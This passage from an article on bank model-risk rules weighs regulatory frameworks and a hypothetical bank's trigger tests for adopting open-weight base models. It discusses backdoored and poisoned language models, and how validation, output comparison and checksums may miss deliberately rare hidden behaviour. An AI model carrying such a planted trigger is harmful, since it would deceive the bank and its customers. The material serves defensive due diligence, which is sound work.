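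The most important change for adopters of base models is that a footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The regulators excluded these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but still expect banks to base their controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover on their general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. An opinion piece in American Banker criticizes leaving bankers to work out the answers themselves in the meantime.

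It can be hard to tell whether SR 26-2 covers a fine-tuned model. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a generative base model so that it only outputs a fraud score for each payment. The base is generative, but the finished model turns data into a quantitative estimate, which is how SR 26-2 defines a model. The bank would be prudent to treat the finished model as covered.

Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 assumes a bank can learn things that a base model's adopter often can't. It recommends that a bank understand the design and development data of a supplier's model, but acknowledges that the supplier may withhold its code, data or methods. When a bank can't easily assess a model's theory, the guidance suggests comparing the model with others or using methods that explain its outputs. Comparison can reveal poor accuracy, but it may miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model may do as well as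 other models on every ordinary task.

Checking outputs against real outcomes is also harder. A lender can compare predicted defaults with the loans that later went unpaid, but a summary has no later outcome to check, so someone has to read the source document and judge what the summary left out. The whole method was designed for models with unintentional errors, and it can easily miss behaviour that an attacker made rare on purpose.

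Rules on suppliers fit no better, as the table shows. The American agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties covers business arrangements "by contract or otherwise", so a downloaded model isn't automatically exempt because there is no signed contract. But there may be nobody to negotiate with. Bot Mutiny reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer.

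| Rules | What they expect of a bank | Difficulty with a downloaded base model |
|---|---|---|
| US third-party guidance, 2023 | Plan, vet the supplier, agree a contract, monitor it and prepare to end the relationship | The developer may not know the bank is using its model |
| UK model risk principles, SS1/23, in force since May 2024 | List models, rank them by risk and validate them independently, including bought ones | The validator still can't see the training data |
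| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025 | Register contracts for technology services and plan exits from those that support critical functions | A free download may create no service contract to register |
| Singapore's proposed AI risk guidelines, November 2025 | List AI uses, rate them by impact, complexity and reliance, and control them throughout their life | The bank must judge a supplier that may answer no questions |

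The British principles fit language models better than the new American guidance in one respect. Their definition of a model covers qualitative as well as quantitative output, and they don't exclude generative AI. However, they apply in full only to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

A bank that pays a hosting company to run the model can get a contract covering security, availability and notice of changes. But the host didn't train the model and can't know everything that went into it, so its promises are much weaker evidence about the weights than about its own service.

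### NIST, OWASP and the EU AI Act

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and applies to any industry. It groups the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists third-party components among the main risks. Separate NIST guidance on secure software development includes recommendations for organisations that acquire AI models as well as those that build them. The framework is useful for assigning responsibilities, but it contains no test for approving a base model.

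OWASP's 2025 list addresses the technical problem more directly, with separate entries for supply chain weaknesses and for poisoned data and models. It recommends checking where a model came from and verifying its files with signatures or checksums. Neither check detects tampering by the original developer.

Under the EU AI Act, an adopter can become a provider with its own legal duties. Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. They must also keep technical documentation, unless the model is an open-source release that meets certain conditions and doesn't pose what the Act calls systemic risk. An adopter can use the published summary in its due diligence, but the summary describes only broad data sources and won't reveal 250 poisoned documents.

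Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For full training of the same model, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so if the original was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5 trillion. Fine-tuning on 50 million tokens uses about a hundred-thousandth of that threshold.

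Unlike most adopters, Cursor probably exceeded the threshold. If a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into Kimi and three quarters into Cursor's training, the modification took three times as much as the original, or nine times the threshold. A company in that position would have to document its own changes and training data if it offered the model in the EU, but it wouldn't have to reconstruct Moonshot's.

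Other duties under the Act depend on what the product does, so an adopter far below the threshold may still have some.

### One model for two jobs at an invented bank

Larkfield, a hypothetical American bank with $60 billion in assets, is considering a foreign open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. The bank's research team wants to use it to summarize companies' public filings, and the payments team wants its help writing the software that sends customers' money.

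The early steps are the same for both teams. The bank downloads the original files, records their checksums and confirms that the licence allows internal commercial use. The developer isn't on any relevant government list. It has published a general description of its training data but doesn't answer the bank's questions about who could change the weights. Microsoft's scanner finds no trigger in the downloaded model.

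| | Summarising public filings | Writing payment code |
|---|---|---|
| Worst likely result of hidden behaviour | A summary leaves out a debt and an analyst gives bad advice | A flaw lets someone redirect payments |
| Who could supply a trigger | Any company whose filing the model reads | A person who can add text to the code, or the bank's own file names by accident |
| Private data needed for fine-tuning | None | The bank's source code, which may contain passwords |
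| Chance of noticing a bad output | Good, because analysts can open the filing | Poor until someone exploits the flaw |
| Rating | Moderate | High |
| Test of the fine-tuned model | 300 filings, each with the real company name and with an invented one | 800 coding tasks, half of which mention the bank and its systems |
| Result | 9 serious errors with real names, 8 with invented ones | 11% of programs flawed with the bank's name, 10% without |
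| Decision | Approved for one year, with conditions | Refused |

The summary test shows no sign that company names affect the model, but about 3% of summaries contain a serious error. If the team reads 2,000 filings a year, that would mean roughly 60 summaries with serious errors. The bank therefore sets conditions that would be sensible for any model. Every figure in a summary must link to the passage it came from, and software checks that the numbers match. An analyst must open the filing before making a recommendation. The model has no outbound network access and can write only to a drafts folder.

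These conditions would miss some problems, such as a planted behaviour that drops a warning containing no numbers. The bank therefore has a model from a second developer summarise one filing in ten, and an analyst reads both summaries alongside the original. The second model is also the replacement for the first, and the team switches to it for a day every quarter.

The coding test is much less precise than the bank needs, though its result looks almost as reassuring. With 400 programs in each group, the one-point difference has a margin of error of about four points, so mentioning the bank could raise the share of flawed programs by about five points. If the payments team accepted 2,000 generated programs a year, a five-point increase would add 100 flawed ones. If code review and automated scanning caught 90% of those, ten would still reach the payment system, and more might get through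 if a skilled attacker had designed the flaws.

Ordinary mistakes are a bigger problem, because at a 10% flaw rate the same calculation leaves 20 flawed programs a year even without tampering. The bank concludes that no model should write the code that authorises payments, and has its engineers write it. For less sensitive parts of the payment system, it chooses a supplier that will name its base model in the contract, give notice of changes and accept some liability. That supplier's model could also contain a backdoor, so the bank runs the same tests and keeps the same code review.

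Legal risk is another reason for the refusal. Larkfield processes payments for a federal agency, and Congress could adopt the House committees' proposed ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work. If the developer is Chinese, a ban could force the bank to replace the model in its payment software at short notice. The summaries are not part of that contract.

Six months later, the research team asks to send the summaries directly to clients. The weights haven't changed, but clients may act on a summary without opening the filing, and the bank can't easily undo advice they have already followed. The original approval doesn't cover this use, so the bank rates it separately and keeps the summaries internal until it decides.
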